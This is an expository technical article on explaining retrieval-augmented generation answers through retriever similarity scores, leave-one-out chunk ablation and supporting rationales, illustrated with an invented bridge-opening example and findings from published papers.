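# Explaining retrieval-augmented answers by similarity scores, chunk ablation and extracted rationales

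## What is there to explain in an answer built from retrieved text?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions in two stages. A search component finds pieces of text that match the question, and a language model then writes an answer with those pieces in its prompt. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. People can inspect and revise facts in a searchable collection of texts more easily than facts stored in a language model's trained weights.

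Much of the appeal of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the prospect of tracing an answer back to a text. The survey *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) lists this transparency among RAG's core promises and names healthcare, finance and law as fields that need it. It also concedes that RAG systems remain opaque when retrieval fails or the model overrides the retrieved facts. Three kinds of trace are common: the similarity scores the system used to choose chunks of text, the change in the answer when someone removes chunks, and the short spans the system presents as grounds for its answer. Each can be taken for "the source of the answer", but they can point to different text.

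### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system's builders cut a collection of texts into chunks, each about a paragraph long. Lewis and colleagues cut the Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21 million non-overlapping chunks of 100 words. In the university lecture *Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Shi (2026) gives 200 to 300 tokens as the usual size and recommends a sliding window. (A token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes, is a short word or a fragment of a longer one.) Chunk size limits any later explanation, because a trace that names whole chunks cannot show which sentence in a chunk mattered.

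A trained network then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be compared with the embeddings of other texts. The retriever embeds the question too and gives chunks a similarity score. In the system of Lewis and colleagues, this score is the dot product of the two embeddings, calculated by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. The retriever returns the *k* chunks with the highest scores. Lewis and colleagues used a *k* of 5 or 10 in training, and they used an approximate search to avoid scoring all 21 million chunks for each question.

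Some systems score a chunk more than once. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) picked 30 chunks with BM25, a formula that rewards words shared with the query, then reordered them with a neural model and kept the top five. Each of those five has two scores from different calculations, so an explanation that quotes "the score" needs to specify which one.

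The chosen chunks go into the prompt beside the question. Together they form the context, and the language model that reads them is the generator. In the original design, Lewis and colleagues had the generator work from the question and one chunk at a time, then averaged the resulting probabilities, weighting them by the retriever's scores. This matters for tracing because each chunk's score was used directly in calculating the answer's probability. Wallat and colleagues put all five chunks into one prompt. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of system as two functions. The retriever takes a question and a collection and returns a set of chunks, and the generator takes the question and that set and returns an answer. The scores are not among the generator's inputs.

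The generator writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the context, the question and the answer so far, and the system selects a token on that basis. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, define the probability of a whole response *R*, given a context *C* and a question *Q*, as the product of its token probabilities:

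p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × p(r₃ | C, Q, r₁, r₂) × …

Products of many numbers below 1 quickly become tiny, so researchers usually take the logarithm. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. It is 0 for a response that is certain and falls further below 0 as the response becomes less likely. The difference between two log-probabilities is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities.

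Researchers can measure the effect of the context by keeping the original answer fixed, changing the chunks in the prompt, and calculating the probability that the generator now assigns to the same tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues and Randl and colleagues both use this method, which avoids the need to compare two answers with different wording. The method also works for part of an answer. To trace a single date, researchers keep the words before it fixed and calculate only the probability of the date.

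An answer can also come from outside the context, from the generator's trained weights. Lewis and colleagues call these weights parametric memory and the searchable index non-parametric memory. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of real user questions, their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved chunk contained the answer. A system that can only copy spans from chunks would have answered none of them. A single phrase can draw on both parametric memory and context. When the system wrote a quiz clue that mentioned two Hemingway novels, a chunk that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* stood out at the word "Sun", but no chunk stood out after that word. When Lewis and colleagues gave only "The Sun" to a generator without retrieval, it completed the title.

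### The bridge example

The different traces can conflict, as in the following example, whose numbers are invented. A user asks when a certain bridge opened. The retriever returns four chunks, and all four go into the prompt.

| Chunk | Content | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| C | Description of the bridge's design, without a date | 0.84 |
| A | The bridge's history page, with the opening date 1932 | 0.79 |
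| B | A newspaper article, also with the opening date 1932 | 0.71 |
| D | A text on another bridge, which opened in 1936 | 0.66 |

The generator answers "1932". This answer has probability 0.90 if the context contains A or B (or both), and 0.10 if it contains neither. Removing both dated chunks therefore cuts the probability ninefold and lowers its natural logarithm by about 2.2, from about −0.11 to −2.30. The remaining 0.10 may come from parametric memory or from a guess at a likely year for a bridge.

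### Four meanings of "why this answer?"

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) remark in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that there are many ways to explain why a language model gave a particular answer. For a RAG system, it helps to separate at least four questions.

- **Why did the retriever return these chunks?** Similarity scores address this. C came first because its embedding matched the question's best, even though it contains no date. Sudhi, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Towards End-to-End Model-Agnostic Explanations for RAG Systems*, treat the retriever's choice as a separate thing to explain: they test single words of a chunk for their effect on its score, and sentences of the prompt for their effect on the answer.
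- **Which chunks changed the answer?** This is a matter for ablation, which means removing part of the context and measuring how the output changes (leave-one-out, the simplest version, removes one chunk at a time). In the bridge example the answer depends on A and B. C has no effect on it, whatever its score.
- **Which text supports the answer?** A rationale, a short span such as "opened in 1932" in chunk A, addresses this. The same span in B would do equally well. A reader can check the support by comparing the span with the answer, without access to the generator.
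- **By what process did the model reach the answer?** None of the three traces addresses this directly. Researchers who pursue it usually look inside the model. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, for instance, ran one model with a relevant document and again with an irrelevant one, and swapped internal activations between the runs to find the components that lead it to write a citation.

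A user can also ask the model where its answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) calls the reply a "source report" and treats it as another claim about how the answer arose. That claim is hard to check when a document and the model's parametric knowledge both support the answer.

### Support and cause

Much of the confusion between traces comes from the word "attribution", which researchers use for both support and cause. Worledge and colleagues proposed separate terms for the two. Corroborative attribution means identifying text that supports a statement. Depending on the test, the text must contain the statement's exact words, paraphrase it, or logically imply it. None of these tests depends on the model, so the same texts would corroborate the statement if a different model had produced it.

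Contributive attribution identifies text that caused the model to produce the statement. Worledge and colleagues defined this for training data, by comparison with a model trained without the text. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. On one version of their test, a training text contributed if a model trained without it would answer only "at least 3,000 kilometers". It did not contribute if that model would answer "3,475,000 meters", because the content is the same. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the two terms to context, where the comparison takes much less compute because one can delete the text from the prompt and run the same model again.

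Mistakes show why both notions are useful. Suppose the generator had misread D and answered "1936". Corroborative attribution would find nothing, because no chunk supports that date for this bridge. Contributive attribution should lead to D, which anyone repairing the system would want to know. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a similar misreading to explain why they prefer contributive attribution. They also describe the opposite case, in which a statement comes from pre-training. A contributive method should then attribute it to no part of the context, even if several chunks corroborate it.

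Citations in an answer raise the same issue, because readers tend to take them as evidence that the cited document both supports the answer and was used to produce it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation *correct* if the cited document supports the statement. To be *faithful*, the citation must also point to a retrieved document that had a causal impact on the statement. In their example, a model answers "What is the capital of Germany?" with "Berlin". Document 1 states that Berlin is the capital, and document 2 praises Berlin's night-life.

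If the model took the answer from document 1 and cites document 1, the citation is correct and faithful. If the model answered from parametric memory and then cited document 1 because it matches, the citation is still correct but not faithful, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. A citation of document 2 based only on the word "Berlin" is not even correct. The two citations of document 1 look the same on the page, so a reader who checks the source will approve both. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) adopts the same definitions and states that support is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful citation.

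Wallat and colleagues also illustrate a less obvious case, in which the model used the cited document but the document does not contain the statement. Their definition does not count this citation as faithful, because a faithful citation must also be correct. Most research on explanation uses "faithful" more broadly. If the generator misread D, answered "1936" and cited D, the citation would accurately identify where the date came from but still fail the definition.

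The causal condition is also harder to test than the support condition. According to Wallat and colleagues, it implies that changing the relevant information in a faithfully cited document should change either the statement or the way the model arrives at it. The second possibility complicates testing, because if someone altered the date in chunk A, the generator could fall back on B and still answer "1932", even if it had relied on A the first time.

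### Faithful and plausible explanations

The wider sense of "faithful" draws heavily on Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They call an explanation plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the program reasoned. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

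Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures only plausibility. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people perform better without matching the model's reasoning. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's decision.

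This affects how to read user studies of RAG explanations. Sudhi and colleagues asked people to mark the parts of the input they thought were significant, and compared these with the parts their ablation method identified as significant to the generator. The agreement was fairly high, with an F1 score of 76.9% (F1 penalises both missed and superfluous parts). By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, this result is about plausibility. Sudhi and colleagues note that their explanations are approximate and do not necessarily show how the model works. In the bridge example, almost anyone would accept "opened in 1932" in chunk A as the explanation of the answer, and would do so just as readily if the generator had taken the date from chunk B.

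Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, because an explanation approximates the model's decision process and so loses information. They want faithfulness judged by degree instead, and the degree might differ between models, tasks and even single inputs. There is no agreed way to measure it. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the resulting conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

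Researchers differ on how much can be learned without examining the model's internals. Van Dort and Heuss hold that faithfulness cannot be observed from inputs and outputs alone, since a model can write identical text from a document or from memory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues think contributive attributions are, in principle, easy to evaluate, because removing context that led to a response should substantially change it. The two positions are closer than they sound, since a single answer does not reveal its origin, but deleting chunks can show what it depends on. In the bridge example, the fall from 0.90 to 0.10 establishes that the answer depends on having at least one of A and B. But the same fall would occur whether the generator copied the date from A, copied it from B, or used either one to confirm a date it already held weakly in memory.

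## What does a similarity score explain?

Of the three traces, similarity scores take the least extra computation, because the retriever has to calculate them anyway. How much they explain depends on the formula. Some scores are sums whose terms a person can read, while others are single numbers produced by a network.

### BM25 and shared words

BM25 adds up one term for each question word that also occurs in the chunk:

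BM25(q, d) = Σₜ IDF(t) × f(t, d) × (k₁ + 1) / ( f(t, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / L) )

Here f(t, d) is the number of times word t occurs in chunk d, |d| is the chunk's length, and L is the average length in the collection. The setting k₁ (often 1.2) limits how much repeating a word raises the score, and b (often 0.75) sets the penalty for long chunks. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. A common version is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where n of the N chunks contain the word.

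Suppose the user in the bridge example typed "When did the bridge open?" (without the bridge's name, to keep the sum short). The index skips common words such as "when" and treats "opened" as a form of "open". Of the collection's 10,000 chunks, 400 contain "bridge" and 900 contain "open", so the two words have weights of 3.2 and 2.4. All four chunks have average length.

| Chunk | Term for "bridge" | Term for "open" | BM25 score |
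|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5.1 (3 mentions) | 2.4 (1 mention) | 7.5 |
| A | 4.4 (2 mentions) | 2.4 (1 mention) | 6.8 |
| C | 5.7 (5 mentions) | 0 | 5.7 |
| D | 3.2 (1 mention) | 2.4 (1 mention) | 5.6 |

The table explains these scores completely. C mentions the bridge most often but ranks below A and B because it never mentions an opening. If the index failed to match "opened" with "open", the third column would be all zeros and C would rank first, and anyone reading the terms could spot the fault.

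The drawback of this clarity is that a synonym adds nothing to a BM25 score. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, tested retrievers on 46 short texts about things people like, then replaced the words for those things with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's performance fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for one of the neural embedding models.

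### One embedding per text

Embedding retrievers usually compare texts by cosine similarity, the dot product of the two embeddings divided by their lengths:

cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + …) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Cosine similarity is also a sum, but over the dimensions of the embeddings, which have no agreed meaning. Rotating all the embeddings together would change the individual terms but leave every cosine the same, so reporting that dimension 212 contributed 0.04 would explain nothing.

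Some search software logs distances instead of similarities. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) shows that for embeddings of length 1, the squared straight-line distance equals 2 × (1 − cosine). The two measures then rank chunks identically, and neither is easier to interpret.

A single embedding summarises the whole chunk. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) warns that a high score may therefore reflect overall relatedness while missing evidence in one place. Chunk C could score 0.84 because every sentence in it is about the right bridge and the missing date lowers the score only slightly.

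### Late interaction and rerankers

ColBERT, a retriever that Khattab and Zaharia introduced in 2020, keeps a separate embedding for every token. It finds the best-matching chunk token for each question token and adds up the matches, a method called late interaction:

s(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

This score does break down into readable parts. For chunk A, the explanation might pair "open" with "opened" at 0.9 and "when" with "1932" at 0.6. In chunk C, which has no date, the best match for "when" might reach only 0.3. However, the network processes the whole chunk before it produces any token's embedding, so the embedding of "1932" also carries information from the words around it. A pair therefore shows where the match occurred but not everything that caused it.

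A cross-encoder takes the question and the chunk as one text and returns one score. Its layers mix the words of both, so there are no separate embeddings to compare, and the score isn't a sum that can be split into terms. The model also needs a full run for every question–chunk pair, so systems normally use it as a reranker, to reorder a shortlist from a faster retriever.

Reading the texts together can help a great deal. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, all 46 of their short texts and 1,000 questions at once, and it picked the right texts for every question. The best embedding model ranked fewer than 60% of the right texts in its top two. But a language model used this way may return only a list of chunks, which explains even less than a cross-encoder's score does.

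### Which words raised the score?

For single embeddings and cross-encoders, word-level reasons require a second calculation. The simplest is to delete one word, score the chunk again and record the drop, as Sudhi and colleagues do for embedding retrievers. They report that their explanations were 64.7% complete compared with the words users had marked as significant, a measure of plausibility. Deleting single words understates the importance of repeated words. If a chunk names the bridge five times, removing one mention may barely change the score, even though the name is the main reason for the match.

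Integrated gradients is a method that changes all the words gradually. It starts from a baseline, an uninformative version of the text, and moves in small steps to the real text. At each step it measures the slope of the score with respect to each token's input vector. The attribution of token i is its average slope multiplied by the distance its vector has moved:

βᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) · ∫₀¹ ∂s(x⁰ + α(x − x⁰)) / ∂xᵢ dα

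Here x is the real input, x⁰ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 to 1. Adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in height, so the attributions must add up to the difference between the two scores:

Σᵢ βᵢ = s(x) − s(x⁰)

Suppose chunk A scores 0.79 and its baseline scores 0.30. The attributions must then add up to the difference, 0.49. For example, the bridge's name might contribute 0.20, "opened" 0.14, "1932" 0.02 and everything else 0.13. The attributions don't explain the baseline score of 0.30.

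The baseline therefore affects the explanation, and no baseline is neutral. Randl and colleagues tried four (zeros, the mask token, the padding token and the unknown-word token) on two embedding retrievers, DRAGON and Arctic Embed 2. For each baseline, they masked the chunk's tokens from most to least important, then in the opposite order, and measured the area between the two score curves. A random ordering gets about 0 on this test. The unknown-word baseline did best, with 0.50 and 0.73 for the two retrievers, while padding got 0.41 and 0.67. Using only the slope at the real text, without the path from a baseline, got 0.21 and −0.18.

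Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, and comparing the sum of the attributions with the score difference tests that approximation. With 100 steps, Randl and colleagues found that the chunk attributions added up to 98–99% of the score difference. With 10 steps, the figures were 89% and 77%. A close match confirms the arithmetic but is little evidence that the baseline is a good choice. The padding baseline they used passed easily, although it did worse than the unknown-word baseline on the masking test.

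Attributions for a chunk's words do not show which question words they matched. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended integrated gradients to pairs of tokens, one from each text. Their method shifts the embeddings so that the baseline always scores zero, which makes the contributions in the resulting table add up to the whole score. In one example, the table links "not … good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other.

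The exact version requires retraining the model to use dot products, so it explains the modified retriever rather than the one in service. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) reports that an approximate version works on unmodified models and correlates well enough with the exact one.

A short list of highlighted words can mislead even when its numbers are correct. Möller and colleagues found that the top 5% of token pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Many contributions are negative, so a few large positive pairs can add up to more than the score. To bring the standard deviation below 5%, they had to include at least 78% of all pairs.

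Randl and colleagues conclude from their attributions that embedding retrievers still rely heavily on keywords. Nouns and names made up over 70% of the most important words for Arctic Embed 2 and about half for DRAGON. On PopQA, a set of questions about named entities, 99% of the question words appeared among the more important half of the chunk tokens for DRAGON, compared with 30% for Arctic Embed 2. The evidence for keyword matching is therefore strong for DRAGON but much weaker for Arctic Embed 2, and questions about named entities probably favour names anyway.

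### The smallest edit that changes the ranking

Attributions share out a score, but a chunk's place in the prompt depends on its rivals too. A counterfactual explanation takes them into account by looking for the smallest edit that would have dropped the chunk from the top k. For deletions, this means finding the smallest set of words E such that

s(q, d without E) < s₍ₖ₊₁₎

where s₍ₖ₊₁₎ is the score of the best chunk that missed the cut.

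Suppose a fifth chunk in the bridge example scored 0.60. Deleting "1932" from A lowers its score from 0.79 to 0.78. Deleting the bridge's name lowers it to 0.63, and deleting both the name and "opened" lowers it to 0.55. If no other edit of one or two words lowers A's score below 0.60, A was in the prompt because it names the bridge and mentions an opening. The date, which is all the user wanted, made almost no difference. If the fifth chunk had scored 0.65, deleting the name alone would have been enough to remove A from the prompt.

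Finding the smallest edit can require computing many scores. A chunk of 100 words has 4,950 possible pairs of words to delete and 161,700 triples, and each needs a new score. A faster search repeatedly deletes the word whose removal lowers the score most, but it can miss a smaller edit. Several edits may also tie for smallest. Deletion also produces broken sentences, for which a network's scores may be erratic. BM25 scores are easy to recompute by hand, although deleting words shortens the chunk and so slightly raises the remaining words' contributions to the score.

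### What merged rankings hide

Many systems run BM25 alongside an embedding search and merge the two lists. The two scores are on different scales, so a popular method, reciprocal rank fusion, discards them and uses only the ranks:

RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of d in each list)

In the bridge example, the embedding search ranks the chunks C, A, B, D, and BM25 ranks them B, A, C, D. C is first and third, so its merged score is 1/61 + 1/63 = 0.03227. B is third and first, so it gets the same score. A is second in both lists and gets 1/62 + 1/62 = 0.03226, which puts it in third place by less than 0.00001.

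The merged score does not show that C did well on embeddings and poorly on shared words, or that B did the reverse. It also omits the margins between the original scores. C's BM25 score of 5.7 was far behind A's 6.8 and barely ahead of D's 5.6, but a score of 6.7 would have given C the same merged result. Anyone who wants to explain the ranking later needs a record of both original lists, with their scores.

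### Can cosine values be arbitrary?

Even an unmerged cosine may mean less than it seems to. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied simple linear models that recommend items to users by the dot product of their embeddings. Doubling one dimension in every user embedding and halving the same dimension in every item embedding changes the cosines but not the dot products.

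The same arithmetic applies to a question with embedding (1, 1) and two chunks with embeddings (3, 1) and (1, 3). Both dot products are 4, and both cosines are 0.89. Rescaling doubles the question's first coordinate and halves each chunk's, so the question becomes (2, 1) and the chunks become (1.5, 1) and (0.5, 3). The dot products are still 4, but the cosines are now 0.99 and 0.59.

Whether this matters depends on the training objective. Steck and colleagues compared two common ways of penalising large values during training. If the penalty applies only to the product of the user and item embeddings, every such rescaling is an equally good solution, and the cosines depend on whichever one training reached. If the penalty applies to the users and items separately, the cosines are unique. Their proof covers only linear models, but they expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, including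 those in most retrievers.

Bouhsine replies that the fault lies in training on one measure and searching with another. Many modern embedding models fix every embedding at length 1 during training, which removes the freedom to rescale. Shortening the embeddings to length 1 afterwards does not help, because the arbitrary scaling is already in them. (His proof overlooks special arrangements in which stretching one dimension exactly offsets shrinking another, but a large collection of chunks is very unlikely to fall into one.)

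This is a good answer for models trained that way, and Steck and colleagues themselves list training on cosine similarity as a remedy. But it doesn't establish Bouhsine's further claim that such scores reflect genuine semantic relationships, because a unique value can still be a poor measure of relevance. Steck and colleagues leave open whether cosines measure relevance well even in the linear model where they are unique.

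### Chunks that a retriever cannot rank first

A different objection concerns the number of dimensions. Weller and colleagues asked how many an embedding needs if some question is to retrieve each possible set of k chunks out of n. They required the chosen chunks to score at least 2γ above all the others, and proved that the number of dimensions D must satisfy

D ≥ ln(number of possible sets) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

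Each set needs its own question embedding, and only a limited number of embeddings can fit into a given number of dimensions while keeping a minimum distance from one another. For a million chunks and γ = 0.1, sets of 1,000 chunks need at least 3,296 dimensions, while sets of 10 need at least 52. Current embeddings often have a thousand dimensions or more, so the bound alone is no obstacle for a prompt with five or ten chunks. Real requirements are higher than the bound. When Weller and colleagues optimised embeddings directly for all pairs from 100 texts, they needed more than 18 dimensions, although the bound is only 4.

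Their experiments with trained models are more worrying for RAG. They built a collection of 50,000 short texts, such as "Jon likes apples", and asked questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with two correct texts. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct texts into the top 100. The number of dimensions cannot be the whole reason, because the models also failed on a version with only 46 texts, which fits into 12 dimensions if the embeddings are optimised directly.

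Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, attribute much of the trouble to the network that embeds the question. They kept the chunk embeddings fixed and used the right answers to search for the best possible embedding of each question. On nearly all of 20 datasets, this embedding retrieved over 95% of the relevant texts, while trained networks rarely got above 50% on new questions. The first figure is a generous upper bound because no real system knows the answers in advance, and Wikum and colleagues accept that part of the gap may come from their own training setup.

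Late interaction did far better on the collection about people's likes. After training on similar questions, a ColBERT-style model found 99.8% of the correct texts for new ones, and a large single-embedding model found 6.8%. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) adds theoretical support for the difference by constructing retrieval tasks that require exponentially large single embeddings but only moderately large sets of embeddings. A low score in a trace is therefore weak evidence that a chunk is irrelevant, because the retriever may have embedded the question badly.

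### Comparing scores and finding what is missing

A score of 0.79 has no fixed meaning across questions. BM25 and ColBERT scores tend to grow with the length of the question, because each additional word or token can add a term. Single-embedding scores have a less obvious problem, which is visible in the training loss that *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* gives for such retrievers:

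loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the score of a relevant text, the s⁻ are the scores of irrelevant ones, and τ is a constant. Adding 0.1 to every score for one question leaves the loss unchanged, so training rewards the right order within a question but gives no reason to expect a score of 0.79 to mean the same thing for another question. Comparing scores between models is also unreliable, because in some models nearly all embeddings point in similar directions and even unrelated texts get high cosines.

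Calibration is the usual remedy. Developers collect pairs of questions and chunks that people have judged relevant or irrelevant, then fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities, such as p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + c))). This makes a threshold easier to interpret, but a single rising curve doesn't change the order of the chunks, so C would still rank above A. It also can't correct scores that tend to be high for one question and low for another. Developers have to fit a new curve for each new retriever, and may have to for a new collection too.

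None of this helps with chunks that never appear in the log. Suppose an engineer's report in the collection states that "the crossing was inaugurated in 1932", but it ranks 40th. A log of the top four chunks omits it. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) uses the term "blind spots" for entities that off-the-shelf retrievers miss, and finds that simple classifiers can predict them. Reranking can move the report up if the first search returns 50 candidates, but not if it returns 20. To estimate how much a retriever misses, developers need test questions whose relevant chunks they already know.

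The similarity scores of the retrieved chunks, the scores of competing chunks and any reranking or merging steps together explain why each chunk in the prompt was included and at what rank. The system determines these scores and ranks before the generator reads anything. If it passes on only the text of the chunks, replacing the generator would leave every score unchanged. Determining whether the generator relies on the highest-scoring chunks therefore requires evidence from the generator itself.

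## What does removing one chunk show?

The most direct way to get such evidence is to take a chunk out of the prompt and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. Doing this for each chunk in turn, with all the others in place, produces leave-one-out scores. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of chunk i as

LOO(i) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without chunk i, Q)

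As before, R is the response, C the full context and Q the question. A positive score means that the response is less likely without the chunk. The calculation has four steps:

1. Let the generator answer from the full context, and record the answer's tokens and their probabilities.
2. Delete one chunk from the prompt and leave everything else alone.
3. Feed the recorded answer back in, and read off the probability the generator now gives to each of its tokens.
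4. Add up the new log-probabilities, subtract the total from the original one, put the chunk back and move on to the next.

Step 3 makes the generator follow the original answer even where it would now write something else. *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) calls this teacher forcing.

Suppose that in the bridge example the retriever had missed the newspaper article B, so that the prompt contains only C, A and D.

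| Chunk removed | Probability of "1932" | Drop in probability | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – | – |
| C | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| D | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

A's leave-one-out score is ln 0.90 − ln 0.10, or ln 9. C has the highest similarity score in the prompt, but its leave-one-out score is zero.

Because the score measures ratios, a fall from 0.0009 to 0.0001 would also give a score of 2.20, although the answer was improbable to begin with. Researchers set the cutoff for a meaningful score by convention. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a piece of context as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement by at least a factor of two, which corresponds to a score of at least 0.69 in either direction. Liu and colleagues used a statistical outlier test that compares each score with the others from the same context.

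Scores can also be negative. If the date in D had distracted the generator, deleting D might have raised the probability of "1932" from 0.90 to 0.95, and D would have scored −0.05. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets negative scores to zero and converts the rest into shares of the total. Shares are easy to read, but they hide the size of the effect. A chunk with a score of 0.02 gets 100% if no other chunk has a positive score, just as A does with 2.20. Anyone repairing a RAG system would probably want the negative scores too, because they identify chunks that make the answer less likely.

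### Deleting, masking or replacing

Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the text, and mention a placeholder as an alternative. Deletion can also shift the positions of the other chunks. When C is deleted, A moves from second place to first. If the generator relies more on text near the start of the prompt, A's new position could change the answer's probability, and C's score would include that change.

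In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) avoid the shift in position by masking attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws information from earlier tokens. Every layer skips the masked tokens, so the model computes exactly what it would if the text were gone and the remaining tokens kept their original positions. Masking requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial model rarely have.

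Deleting single sentences can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a context that places John in Boston and Charlie in New York, then adds that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, they kept a document's title in the prompt as long as any of its sentences remained, so a sentence's score leaves out whatever the title contributes.

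A placeholder keeps the other chunks in place but adds text of its own. A note that a passage is missing might prompt the generator to reply that it lacks the information. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) warns that replacing input vectors with zeros or averages can also feed the model artificial information, and that every masking method has some weakness. Substituting a different fact changes what the test measures. If someone altered the date in A to 1941, the chunk would count against "1932", and the probability might fall to 0.02 instead of 0.10. A's score would then be 3.81, partly because of the new date.

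### Is a prompt with a gap a fair test?

A language model learns to predict ordinary text, so removing part of its input may change the output because the input looks strange and not because information is missing. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, raise this objection to tests that erase important words. To measure how strange the edited texts were, they took sentences from film reviews, removed the words that various attribution methods rated most important, and counted an edited sentence as out of distribution if it was less probable than 99% of the unedited ones. The figures are for Gemma-2b, a small model trained to follow instructions, and each range covers three attribution methods.

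| Treatment of the important words | Edited sentences out of distribution |
|---|---|
| Another model replaced them with fluent text | 1–11% |
| Deletion | 20–81% |
| Attention to them set to zero | 63–81% |
| Mask tokens or unknown-word tokens | 93–100% |

When Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh fine-tuned the same model on the reviews, no treatment exceeded 2.3%. The problem therefore depends heavily on whether the model has been fine-tuned, and the general-purpose version is closer to what most RAG systems use.

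These numbers are alarming for word-level explanations, but they don't apply well to whole chunks. Removing the most important words from a short sentence often leaves broken English, while removing one of three chunks leaves an ordinary prompt, the same one the system would have built if the retriever had returned one chunk fewer. Removing a sentence from inside a chunk falls in between. Removing a whole chunk can still cause small problems, such as a numbered list that jumps from 1 to 3.

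*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) proposes a more thorough remedy, which is to train the model on inputs with gaps until they are no longer unusual. But the explanation then describes the retrained model, and users of a closed model cannot retrain it. Without such training, the paper recommends masking attention or using mask tokens, but these were among the worst options for Gemma-2b. Mask tokens suit models that learned to fill in masked words, so a generator that learned only to continue text is unlikely to handle them well.

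Fluent replacements bring in new content, as the altered date in A shows, even though they look safest in the table. Removing the chunk in more than one way is a sensible check. If deleting A lowers the probability of "1932" to 0.10 and swapping A for an unrelated chunk of the same length lowers it to 0.12, the gap left by deletion is not what changed the answer. If the two results were 0.10 and 0.60, the score would depend too much on the method of removal to be worth quoting.

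### Scoring the old answer or writing a new one

Step 3 needs the probabilities of tokens that the user supplies, but some commercial models return only text. Sudhi and colleagues designed their method for such models. They remove one sentence of the prompt at a time, have the generator write a new response, and measure how similar it is to the original. The less similar the new response is, the more important the sentence. The instructions and the question are part of the prompt, so their sentences get scores too.

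Text similarity is a rough substitute for probability. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1936" differ by one character, but only the first is correct. "It was inaugurated in 1932" also gives the correct date but shares few words with either. For short factual answers like these, it would be better to extract the dates and compare them.

Comparing new responses also fails to detect changes that are too small to alter the wording. If removing a chunk lowers the probability of "1932" from 0.90 to 0.60, a generator that always picks the most likely token still answers "1932". The chunk then appears to have no effect, although its leave-one-out score is 0.41. But a new response shows what the generator would have answered instead, which the score doesn't. When removing A lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.10, the generator might answer "1936", name some other year or decline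 to answer, and these need different fixes.

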